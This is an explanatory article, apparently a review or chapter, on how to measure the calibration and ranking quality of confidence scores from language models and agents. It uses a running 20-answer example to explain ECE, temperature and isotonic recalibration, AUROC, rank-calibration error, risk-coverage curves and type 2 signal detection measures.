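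The correction makes the share an unbiased estimate of how often the model would give the chosen answer. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, this measures agreement among the model's answers, which can be perfect even when every answer is wrong. They report that the held-out version had lower calibration error than stated confidence for most combinations of five commercial models and three benchmarks. This suggests that agreement would have been less misleading than stated confidence if both were read as probabilities. It doesn't make agreement a better way to evaluate stated confidence, because a model's "90%" is a separate claim that needs its own check.

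The method also assumes that replies fall into a limited number of equivalent answers. That works for "Who wrote this novel?" but not for a request for an essay. Ten essays may all differ in content, so the largest group would contain only one of them and the confidence would be 0.1 regardless of their quality. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider how to define confidence and correctness for such outputs an open research problem. Calibration error has no clear meaning for a given task until someone defines both.

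### Recalibration

An engineer can often reduce calibration error without changing the model, by recalibrating its confidence scores with a function fitted on the checked cases. This function can take several forms.

Temperature scaling fits a single number, *T*. It converts the confidence *c* to log-odds, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), divides by *T*, and converts the result back to a probability. A *T* above 1 pulls confidence towards 0.5, while a *T* below 1 pushes it towards 0 or 1. When a model chooses among several options, the same operation applies to the whole list of option probabilities, and a high *T* makes them more equal. The fit selects the *T* that minimizes the average penalty −log *q*, where *q* is the probability given to the actual outcome. For the running example, the best *T* is about 2.8.

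A logistic fit (Platt scaling) multiplies the log-odds or any other raw score by a slope, adds a constant, and converts the sum to a probability. The constant lets it correct a general bias towards high or low values, which temperature scaling can't do.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the share correct does not fall as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score, starts from the share correct at each score, and merges neighbours wherever a higher score has a lower share. If three of four answers at 0.3 were correct and three of six at 0.6, it would assign both scores the combined share, six of ten, or 60%. The shares in the running example are 50%, 50% and 70%, which do not fall as the score rises, so isotonic regression leaves them unchanged.

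| Original confidence | Share correct | After temperature scaling | After logistic fit | After isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| ECE: 0.17 | | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |

The low errors in the last row were computed on the same 20 answers used to fit the functions, so they are not evidence that the functions work. An isotonic fit has an ECE of zero on its own fitting cases even if the original scores are random numbers, because each of its outputs is the share correct among the cases that receive it. A logistic fit also always brings the signed gap on its fitting cases to zero. A fair test fits the function on some of the checked cases, then computes ECE only on the rest, without refitting.

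The test measures the score together with that fitted function. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that on tasks with 20 answer options, ECE fell from 0.293 to 0.052 for Granite-3.3-8B and from 0.240 to 0.095 for Qwen3-8B. But before temperature scaling, the procedure also averaged over different orders of the options and corrected for the model's preference for certain option labels. Granite's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% in the process. The lower ECE therefore applies to the complete procedure rather than the original model, and temperature scaling is not the only cause of the reduction.

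The choice of recalibration method can depend on how calibration error is estimated. Roelofs and colleagues compared histogram binning (which replaces each score with the fraction of correct predictions in its bin), temperature scaling and isotonic regression on ten image classifiers. Choosing by ordinary ECE gave the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for only three of the ten. Choosing by an estimator that adapts the number of bins to the data gave the same method for seven.

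All these functions treat answers with the same score alike, so none can fix the earlier example in which 0.8 is too high for law and too low for medicine. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for temperature scaling, where a classifier's confidence can be right on average but too high far from its training data and too low close to it. Their method also uses the disagreement among several separately trained models, so it can lower confidence where the models disagree without lowering it everywhere. When the groups are known in advance, fitting each group separately is simpler, if each has enough checked cases.

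### One confidence value for every answer

If every answer in the running example is given a confidence of 0.6, the overall accuracy, then ECE, the maximum error, the root-mean-square error and the signed gap are all zero. But the confidence values no longer contain any information about individual answers. Someone who accepts only answers with a confidence above 0.65 would accept none. The isotonic values also have an ECE of zero on these cases, but with them the same person would accept ten answers, seven of them correct.

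Better binning would not reveal this, because the constant signal's true calibration error is also zero. The signal makes the same statement about every answer, "this answer comes from a set of which 60% are correct", and that statement is accurate each time. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a system can push its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which makes ECE a poor target for tuning on its own. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, distinguishes the constant signal from the isotonic one.

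Models can come close to this in practice. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports training three models that process images and text to predict their own accuracy, then testing them on kinds of tasks absent from training. The models' average prediction was 13 to 16 points too high before training and within two points of their actual accuracy afterwards. Judged by the signed gap alone, the training was a nearly complete success, but a model learned no more about which kinds of tasks were hard for it from its own results than from another model's.

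### New tasks and new agents

That experiment also bears on whether calibration carries over from the cases used for fitting to new ones. The average level did, but the finer knowledge mostly did not. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, give a possible reason. They trained ten fairly small language models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would assign to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics left out of training. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.04 before training, when the models stated their confidence in words, and 0.73 afterwards, when a trained probe supplied it.

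Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which is 1 − *H*/log *M*, where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the *M* options. Consistency is high whenever the model strongly favours one option, correct or not. If a model gives a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy on the question is 0.01.

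On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, confidence followed accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and the model greatly overestimated its accuracy on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models' confidence also switched to following consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more confidence tended to match consistency rather than accuracy.

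These are correlations and distances for individual questions, and Yax and colleagues did not report ECE, but the mechanism still implies a calibration problem. Consistency is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy where a model is usually right, but a much worse one where it has learned something false. A confidence signal based on consistency will therefore be overconfident on subjects where consistent mistakes are common, and testing on the original subjects cannot measure how common they are elsewhere.

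Changing the system can affect calibration as much as changing the subject. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studies a predictor that uses the record of a coding agent's unfinished run to estimate whether the run will succeed, so that an evaluator can stop it early. For each of ten agents, Cao trained the predictor on the other nine, fitted the logistic recalibration without using the tenth, and compared the scores with the outcomes of the tenth agent's runs. The average score exceeded the actual success rate by 0.019 for runs stopped as likely successes and by 0.106 for runs stopped as likely failures.

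Part of the gap came from differences in how often the agents succeed. Suppose the training agents succeed 70% of the time and a new one 40%. Their odds of success are then 2.33 and 0.67. A score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19, and multiplying those odds by the ratio of the new agent's odds to the training agents' odds lowers the score to 0.84. A correction of this kind reduced the gap for predicted failures from 0.106 to 0.042. But it used the new agents' actual success rates, which nobody would know in advance.

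Cao then tested whether the remaining errors were widespread. A single predictor, trained on eight agents, scored the two left out. The median difference between those two agents' gaps was 0.018 for predicted successes and 0.039 for predicted failures, both under Cao's preset limit of 0.05. Two errors persisted in every check. The predictor was overconfident by about 0.14 when it predicted success for GPT-5-mini, and by about 0.11 when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. In the first audit, before any correction, it had stopped 235 GPT-5-mini runs as successes with an average score of 0.97, but 78% of them succeeded. A second benchmark reproduced neither error, though it produced no early stops for GPT-5-mini to examine. The evidence shows that an acceptable pooled figure can hide an error large enough to matter to people evaluating a single agent, but it doesn't support a general claim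 that calibration fails on new agents.

A similar result appears in robot control, with a different kind of guarantee. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses checked runs to set an alarm threshold intended to keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. On familiar tasks, the limit held in every run for which the method certified a threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, it held in 40% to 86% of runs, depending on the setting.

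Other evidence suggests that calibration can partly transfer to new tasks, and broad training data should help. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) proposes one recalibration function for many models and data sets, and argues that training on three models and ten data sets covers enough patterns of miscalibration for the function to work on new combinations. *CALIBER*, a training method that used mathematics problems, consistently improved calibration on two unrelated question sets, GPQA and TriviaQA, though clear deviations remained. However, *Towards Universal Calibration* judges whether a new task falls within the covered range by comparing confidence with accuracy on that task, which requires someone to check answers from it first.

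These sources give similar practical advice. *Zuse* concludes that moving to a new task requires its own calibration, while moving to a new language on a familiar task requires less. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fits a separate two-parameter function for each of three collections of biological data, and warns that this cannot be done for a new kind of experiment with no past outcomes. A calibration figure from an old task can suggest what to expect on a new one, but it does not measure calibration on the new task.

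### Calibration figures in model reports

If developers published calibration figures, people choosing a model could judge such expectations more easily. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in their review, which covered older releases such as Llama 3 as well as recent ones. They mention the GPT-4 report as an earlier exception. It documented how the model's calibration was affected by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a late stage of training that rewards replies people prefer. They say this kind of training tends to worsen calibration even when accuracy improves, so a figure measured before that stage can't be used for the model afterwards.

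The review dates from around May 2026, so it doesn't cover what developers have published since. At least two later technical reports, *Zuse* and the *AnyJev Technical Report*, include calibration errors. *Zuse* describes a specialised decision model, and the *AnyJev Technical Report* describes a correction procedure for existing models. They show that such reporting is feasible, but not that developers of the largest general-purpose models have adopted it.

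Reporting ECE takes modest extra work for benchmarks with short, checkable answers, because they already supply the outcomes and need only a confidence value for each answer. Anyone publishing an ECE would also need to report the confidence signal, the prompt, the binning rule and any recalibration, and separate figures for each kind of task would be more useful than one pooled number. Ranking models by ECE is still risky because differences in accuracy confound the comparison, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*.

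## Ranking metrics: when only the order of the scores means anything

Ranking metrics measure only how well a score puts correct answers ahead of wrong ones. They can be used for scores such as entropy, which can order answers this way but are not probabilities, so calibration error does not suit them.

### AUROC as a count of pairs

To compute AUROC, an evaluator compares every correct answer with every wrong one. A pair is a win if the correct answer has the higher confidence, a loss if it has the lower, and a tie if the two are equal. Then

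AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / pairs

The running example has 12 correct answers and eight wrong ones, which makes 96 pairs.

| Correct answers | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 at 0.9 | 35 | 21 | 0 |
| 3 at 0.6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 at 0.3 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| All 12 | 41 | 34 | 21 |

AUROC is (41 + 17)/96 = 0.604. That is a little better than guessing, but with so few answers, a useless signal could easily score this high by luck.

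AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, the evaluator lowers a cut-off through the confidence values and plots the share of correct answers at or above it against the share of wrong ones. In the example, a cut-off of 0.9 includes 58% of the correct answers and 38% of the wrong ones, and a cut-off of 0.6 includes 83% and 75%. The area under the curve is again 0.604. This equivalence between the area and the pairwise comparison is a standard result. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses it to build several versions of AUROC that differ only in which pairs they compare.

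### Scales that carry no meaning

Suppose the system in the example had reported 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 instead of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The order of the scores is the same, so AUROC stays at 0.604. ECE rises from 0.17 to 0.36, because the system now reports at least 90% confidence in every answer but is right on only 60%. When the scores are stated percentages, this overconfidence is a serious fault, and AUROC does not detect it.

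For other signals, the scale is arbitrary, so an evaluator needs a metric that ignores it. Multiplying entropy in natural logarithms by 1.44 converts it to bits without changing anything about the answers. The probability of a whole answer and its logarithm give the same order on very different scales. Some methods measure how far a model's internal activations lie from those on questions it is known to handle, and this distance has no natural unit. A ranking metric gives the same result whichever version of a signal is used, once the evaluator has reversed the sign of scores where low means confident.

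The rescaling must apply the same function to every answer and must keep different values different. Length normalisation fails the first condition because its effect depends on the length of the answer. Capping fails the second because it makes all values above the cap equal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that adding the same amount to all of a model's confidences leaves its AUROC unchanged, but this holds only until the values reach the top of the scale. If the system in the example adds 0.5 to every confidence and caps the results at 1, the answers at 0.9 and 0.6 both end up at 1 and AUROC falls to 0.54.

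*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, counts 146 papers that predict whether answers are correct, 81 of which report only ranking metrics. Reporting only ranking metrics is right for entropies, raw token scores and distances, but less satisfactory for the many probes in the survey, whose outputs people may read as probabilities. Liang and colleagues also observe that papers often present ranking results as evidence of calibration, which they are not.

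### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve uses the same order to show what share of the remaining answers are wrong as a system withholds more of its least confident ones.

| Answers kept | Coverage | Wrong among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at 0.9 | 10 of 20 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Those at 0.6 or above | 16 of 20 | 6 | 0.375 |
| All | 20 of 20 | 8 | 0.40 |

Withholding half the answers lowers the error rate from 40% to 30%. Some papers plot accuracy against the share of answers withheld, which shows the same information as the error-rate curve.

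The area under the curve is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. With ties broken at random, the example scores 0.333. A perfect ranking of the same 20 answers would score 0.10 and a constant signal 0.40, so this signal gives less than a quarter of the possible improvement over a constant one.

The area means little without those two reference values. A model that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence has an area of 0.05, which is better than a perfect signal could achieve in the example. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, raise this objection to the area under the accuracy version of the curve, because that area is high for any signal if the model is accurate enough. They also apply it to AUROC, where it is weaker because a constant signal has an AUROC of 0.5 at any accuracy. An operator who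 knows how many answers a reviewer can handle may need only the corresponding point on the curve, since the area also averages in coverages at which nobody will run the system.

### Rank-calibration

Scores with a good AUROC can still be poorly ordered in part of their range. Hathidara trained an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) to state its confidence. The tenth of steps where it was most confident succeeded far more often than average, but within that tenth, higher confidence did not reliably mean more success. This matters to someone who acts only on the very highest scores.

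The "rank-calibration" of Huang and colleagues tests the order along the whole scale. Let *U* be an uncertainty score and reg(*u*) the average correctness of the answers that have the score *u*. The score is rank-calibrated if a lower *u* always goes with a higher reg(*u*). The rank-calibration error (RCE) measures the departure from this:

RCE = E[ |P(reg(*U*′) ≥ reg(*U*)) − P(*U*′ ≤ *U*)| ]

where *U*′ is the score of another answer drawn at random. The last term is an answer's position when all answers are sorted by uncertainty. The term before it is the answer's position when they are sorted by how often answers with that score are actually correct. If the order is right, the two positions agree.

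For a confidence signal, answers are sorted from high to low. If the observed shares correct in the running example are taken as the true ones, the answers at 0.9 have the same position in both rankings, because half of all answers have a confidence of at least 0.9 and the same half are in groups that are at least 70% correct. For the answers at 0.6, the positions differ by 0.2, because 80% of all answers have a confidence at least as high, but 100% are in groups that are at least 50% correct. For the answers at 0.3, both positions are 100%. The answers at 0.6 make up 30% of the total, so RCE is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The whole error comes from ranking the answers at 0.6 above those at 0.3 when both groups are 50% correct. Changing the confidence values to 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 leaves RCE at 0.06 because the order stays the same.

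Huang and colleagues prove that, when outcomes are simply right or wrong, a score without a probability scale can be turned into a perfectly calibrated probability if its RCE is zero, using a function that never reverses or merges two scores. If RCE is above zero, no such function exists, so a logistic fit cannot calibrate the score perfectly, however many checked cases the engineer has. Perfect calibration then requires merging or reordering scores, which histogram binning can do. On the reading test SQuAD, binning lowered the RCE of semantic entropy for GPT-3.5-turbo from 0.100 to 0.037, with one word-overlap measure grading the answers.

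RCE also works with graded outcomes, whereas AUROC needs a pass mark. When Huang and colleagues scored GPT-3.5-turbo's trivia answers by word overlap, the probability of the whole answer had a worse AUROC than the other signals with a pass mark below 0.2, and the best AUROC with a pass mark above 0.8. They saw no principled way to choose between these pass marks. RCE, calculated without a pass mark, was 0.038 for the whole-answer probability and 0.151 for a measure of how much sampled replies differ. A plot of the two positions showed that the second signal went wrong at the uncertain end, where it gave high uncertainty to good answers.

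RCE can't replace AUROC, because it doesn't measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If a signal has two levels, and answers are right 61% of the time at the higher-confidence level and 60% at the lower, its RCE is zero and its AUROC is about 0.505. A constant signal also has an RCE of zero by definition, as it does for calibration error. The RCE estimate also depends on bins, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed its statistical behaviour thoroughly. Their experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2, so the results for particular signals may not hold for current models, although the definition and the proof do.

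### Is AUROC useful outside research?

Del and colleagues preferred AUROC to calibration metrics, while Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment. They are concerned with different decisions, so their positions conflict less than they seem to.

Del and colleagues used AUROC to compare signals on different scales and found that the better signal depended on the subject. Stated confidence ranked answers better than agreement did on most subjects, but on law questions with eight samples, agreement reached an AUROC of 0.668 and stated confidence only 0.594. An engineer can use that result to choose a raw signal for legal work, even if neither signal is a probability.

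Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense are right that readers cannot tell from AUROC how likely a given answer is to be correct. They cannot tell from a value of 0.604 that three in ten of the most confident answers are wrong. They also cannot use AUROC to detect when a shift in the confidence values makes a fixed cut-off unreliable, such as a rule to review every answer below 0.5.

But their objection does not apply to every metric that depends only on order. Like AUROC, the risk-coverage curve does not change when the scores are rescaled, but it gives an error rate that an operator can act on. For a system that always withholds a fixed share of its answers, that error rate is the most useful figure, provided that the test questions resemble the ones the system will face.

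### Ties, missing values and sets without errors

Coarse signals produce many ties. In the running example, 34 of the 96 pairs are tied, and the result depends heavily on how the software treats them. Counting each tie as half gives 0.604, while dropping ties gives 41/62 = 0.66. The formula printed in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense measures only how often the correct answer has strictly higher confidence. Taken literally, it gives 41/96 = 0.43 here and zero for a constant signal. Only the first convention gives 0.5 for a signal that carries no information.

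Ties are a problem for risk-coverage curves too. An operator who wants to keep 13 answers has to choose three of the six tied at 0.6. The error rate is 23% if the file lists the correct ones first, 46% if it lists the wrong ones first, and 35% on average if the three are chosen at random. An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting only coverages at which the confidence value changes, here 10, 16 and 20 answers.

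Some tied scores come from missing data. When Hathidara's agent failed to write a readable confidence, the software filled in 0.5. On recorded runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the untrained agent's AUROC was 0.517 with these defaults included and 0.610 on only the steps where it had stated a confidence. The trained agent reached 0.681, so part of the apparent gain came from learning to write the number. An AUROC close to 0.5 can mean that a signal is uninformative or mostly absent. Counting the missing values shows which is the case.

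AUROC is undefined when every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, because there are no pairs of correct and wrong answers to compare. Reporting 0.5 or 1 in such a case would invent a result. The risk-coverage curve can still be drawn, but with no errors it is flat at zero for every signal, so it can't separate good signals from bad ones. AUROC is hardly more useful for a set with one wrong answer among 20, because it then depends only on where that one answer ranks. Hathidara had this problem in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded. Only two or three tasks had both a successful and a failed attempt, so Hathidara treated the comparison of attempts at the same task as unidentified.

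### Easy tasks, hard tasks and attempts at the same task

A pooled AUROC can be high even if the confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones among questions of the same kind. Suppose a system gives 100 easy questions a confidence of 0.9 each and gets 90 right, and gives 100 hard questions a confidence of 0.5 each and gets 30 right. Within each kind, every answer has the same score, so AUROC is 0.5. When the two kinds are pooled, 75% of the right answers have a confidence of 0.9, compared with 12.5% of the wrong ones, and AUROC rises to 0.81.

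That figure is correct, and the signal would help a manager decide which questions to give to a person. But it would not help anyone choose between several answers to the same question or pick out the ten errors among the easy questions. Del and colleagues reduce this problem by computing AUROC separately for each of their 17 tasks and averaging the results, though questions within a task still differ in difficulty.

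Repeated attempts at the same task allow a stricter test. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, to act in ALFWorld and to state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The training rewarded confidence that was close to the eventual outcome. Hathidara then split AUROC into a comparison between tasks, which gives every step the average confidence of its task, and a comparison within tasks, which compares successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same task. Of the four rewards tested, the one with the largest pooled gain gave these results over the first three steps.

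| Pairs compared | AUROC before | AUROC after | Change on shared tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.790 | +0.101 (0.069 to 0.134) |
| Between tasks | 0.825 | 0.897 | +0.072 (0.029 to 0.115) |
| Within tasks | 0.606 | 0.661 | −0.092 (−0.262 to 0.062) |

In the last row, AUROC rises from 0.606 to 0.661 but the change is negative, because the two averages cover different tasks. Before training, 20 tasks had both successes and failures, and after training 15 did. On the seven tasks in both sets, the estimated AUROC fell. An evaluator who subtracted one average from the other would have reported an improvement that the matched tasks do not show.

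Hathidara concludes that the agent learned earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. The data support this conclusion, but not firmly. Only one of the four rewards produced a gain between tasks whose interval excluded zero, and the comparisons within tasks used only seven to 13 tasks, too few to rule out a useful improvement. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, AUROC within tasks rose by 0.070 over the first three steps (interval 0.010 to 0.130), but Hathidara could not establish whether the reward for accurate confidence caused this.

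The gain in AUROC also would not have helped the agent choose which tasks to attempt. If it had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, it would have succeeded on 36% of them before training and 35% after.

Pooling steps from different points in a run also distorts the AUROC. Successful attempts tend to be shorter, so late steps come mostly from failures. Ranking steps by step number alone, with the earliest highest, gave a pooled AUROC of 0.817 over all steps, compared with 0.740 for the untrained agent's stated confidence. Over the first three steps, the same ranking scored 0.499. Comparing only steps at the same point of the same task removes this effect, and on that measure none of the four rewards produced a clear change.

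### Long tasks

For an agent that works for dozens of steps, the value of a confidence signal depends on when it becomes informative. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Last Step Matters* with five open-weight models on three benchmarks. Two require long web searches, in English and Chinese, and the third is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The agents stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step and attempted each task eight times. The analysis over time covers runs of at least 11 steps.

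Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs went on to succeed. ECE was 0.46, equal to the difference between those two figures, so confidence was too high in practically every bin. Ranking was also poor. Neither stated confidence nor any token-based signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. At the final step, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85, but it was still badly calibrated, with an average of 65% and an ECE of 0.34. It was therefore useful for sorting runs but not for estimating their chance of success.

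The change matters for anyone who wants to stop failing runs early. Halfway through, runs with a confidence below 0.8 failed 68% of the time, hardly more than the average failure rate of 62% across models and benchmarks. At the end, runs with a confidence below 0.8 failed 95% of the time, though fewer than half of all failed runs scored that low.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents switching direction. An agent may be confident in a line of search that it later abandons. On the English web-search benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one detected switch. Confidence had almost no correlation with the final result before the last switch, but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 over the five steps after it. This fits their explanation, but steps after the last switch also come later in the run, when the agent has more evidence, so the switch may not be the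 cause.

Results on coding tasks partly support this account. On TerminalBench 2.0, where agents work in a command line and their actions leave lasting changes, switches were rarer, and halfway through a run, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Each AUROC here compares runs across a whole benchmark, so some of the 0.85 at the final step may come from recognising hard questions rather than from judging the attempt itself.

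Confidence does not work well on every coding task. A small comparison of two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested whether low confidence could identify the decisions that need human review, using 2,004 decisions from four benchmarks. Confidence was a useful signal on structured question answering but had little value on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Li and colleagues used different models and tasks, so the two results do not contradict each other. An operator who plans to use confidence to trigger review needs a ranking result for the same kind of task, at the same point in the work.

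## Counting false-high and false-low answers

Operators rarely treat a confidence of 0.83 differently from one of 0.81. They usually set a level above which they accept an answer, and perhaps a lower level below which they discard it. Two mistakes can follow. A false-high is a wrong answer with confidence at or above the "high" cut-off, and a false-low is a correct answer with confidence at or below the "low" cut-off. With cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.4, the running example looks like this:

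| Confidence | Correct | Wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.8 or above) | 7 | 3 (false-highs) | 10 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Low (0.4 or below) | 2 (false-lows) | 2 | 4 |
| All | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The six answers in the middle enter neither count, although half of them are wrong.

### Two rates for each count

An evaluator can divide each count by two different totals, and the results answer different questions.

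| Rate | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among the high ones | 3 of 10 (30%) | How often is a high-confidence answer wrong? |
| High answers among the wrong ones | 3 of 8 (38%) | What share of the errors would escape someone who checks everything below "high"? |
| Correct answers among the low ones | 2 of 4 (50%) | How often is a low-confidence answer right after all? |
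| Low answers among the correct ones | 2 of 12 (17%) | What share of the system's correct work is lost if low answers are thrown away? |

"A false-high rate of 30%" is therefore ambiguous unless the report says which total it is a share of. The choice of total matters most when accuracy changes. Suppose the system improves until 90% of its answers are correct, but it still gives high confidence to seven in twelve correct answers and three in eight wrong ones. Out of 200 answers, it would give high confidence to 105 correct ones and, on average, 7.5 wrong ones. The share of high-confidence answers that are wrong falls from 30% to 7%, while the share of wrong answers given high confidence stays at 38%. High-confidence answers are now more likely to be correct only because the system makes fewer errors overall, since its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

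### Signals that have a "high" and a "low"

Ordered labels suit these counts because the developer has already divided confidence into levels. Yes/no acts also work, with answering as "high" and abstaining as "low", but counting false-lows then requires seeing the answers that the system withheld. In *The Efficacy of a Metacognitive Training Program in Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment*, a clinical study of people with memory problems, participants first answered each question and then decided whether the answer should count towards their score. A correct answer that counted earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and a withheld one left the score unchanged. Because participants answered every question, the researchers can see how many of the withheld answers were right. An evaluator can likewise ask a language model to answer each question and then decide whether to submit the answer.

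Claimed probabilities need a cut-off fixed in advance. Raw scores such as entropy have no natural cut-off, so an engineer has to choose one on a separate set of checked answers. Choosing it on the same answers that are being counted can make a useless score look good. Suppose a score is unrelated to correctness, and the engineer sets the cut-off just below the three most confident of 20 answers, 12 of which are correct. The chance that all three are correct is 12/20 × 11/19 × 10/18, or 19%. If they are, the engineer could report no false-highs, even though 40% of new answers above the cut-off would be wrong.

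### False alarms and misses about one's own answers

Psychologists count the same mistakes when they study how well people judge their own performance. They use signal detection theory, which models how an observer makes decisions from noisy evidence. A "type 1" judgement is about the world, such as whether a light flashed. A "type 2" judgement is about whether the type 1 judgement was right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, begin with this table:

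| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Type 2 hit | Type 2 miss |
| Wrong | Type 2 false alarm | Type 2 correct rejection |

A false-high is a type 2 false alarm and a false-low is a type 2 miss. These names are easy to confuse with the type 1 terms. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, a review of studies on patients, explains that a type 2 false alarm can follow either kind of type 1 error. For example, a model that confidently reports "no fracture" on an image with a fracture has missed the fracture (type 1), and its confidence is a false alarm (type 2).

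Fleming and Lau define the type 2 false alarm rate as the share of wrong answers given with high confidence, which is 3/8 in the running example. The hit rate is the share of correct answers given with high confidence, which is 7/12. Their table has no middle column, so with one cut-off at 0.8, the example has five misses, made up of the two false-lows and the three correct answers from the middle band.

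Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, their term for ranking, from bias, the general tendency to report high or low confidence. A modest person who rates every answer "low" has no false alarms, however poor their insight. One attempt to remove the bias converts both rates to positions on a standard bell curve and subtracts them:

type 2 *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

In the running example, the formula gives 0.21 − (−0.32) = 0.53 with a cut-off of 0.8. Lowering the cut-off to 0.6 gives 0.97 − 0.67 = 0.29, although the signal is the same. With 20 answers, the difference could be chance, but Fleming and Lau explain why the formula fails in general. It assumes that the evidence behind correct and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. If this is true for type 1 judgements, it cannot be true for the type 2 judgements based on them. Fleming and Lau recommend either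 AUROC or a measure called meta-*d*′.

Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed meta-*d*′ in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* because task ability also affects the older measures. For example, someone who guesses on every question can't tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Meta-*d*′ is the task ability that would produce the observed confidence ratings in an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind each answer. If a person's actual ability *d*′ is 2 and their meta-*d*′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, so their confidence didn't use 30% of the evidence. Maniscalco and Lau later extended the method to each kind of response separately in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, for tasks in which confidence may track accuracy differently for "yes, I saw it" and "no, I didn't" answers.

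The meta-*d*′ method has limited use for language models. Maniscalco's *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d′* describes it for tasks with two choices, and a model that has to name a novelist or write a program has no *d*′ to compare with meta-*d*′. The more useful lesson for AI evaluation is that a false-high count depends on three things: how often the system is wrong, how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and how readily it reports high confidence (its bias). A researcher who wants to measure only the second should use AUROC. But Fleming and Lau point out that excluding bias is an advantage only to someone with a reason to exclude it. An operator usually has no such reason, because a system that marks too many answers "high" causes errors whatever its AUROC.

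### Counts that mislead

A system that never reports high confidence has no false-highs. If every answer in the running example had a confidence of 0.6, the false-high and false-low counts would both be zero. The share of high answers that are wrong would be 0/0, which is undefined and should not be reported as 0%. A report therefore has to give the number of high answers along with the number of false-highs. This number also matters when there are no false-highs, because zero errors among five high answers is much weaker evidence of reliability than zero among 500.

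Moving a cut-off after seeing the data can reverse a comparison. Suppose system A has three wrong answers at 0.95 confidence, system B has five at 0.85, and all their other wrong answers are below 0.8. At a cut-off of 0.8, A looks better because it has three false-highs and B has five. At a cut-off of 0.9, B looks better because it has none and A still has three. Both cut-offs are reasonable, so someone who picks one afterwards can choose the winner. An evaluator with no reason to prefer one cut-off can report several, as long as they are all in the plan.

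Another option is to average the confidence of all the wrong answers, which needs no cut-off. In the running example, the average is 0.64. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to test whether tools make a model overconfident. It compared three set-ups of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model: without tools, with tools and instructions for using them, and after further training in tool use. Each row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups.

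| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, web search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, web search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, running code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, running code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500, running code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

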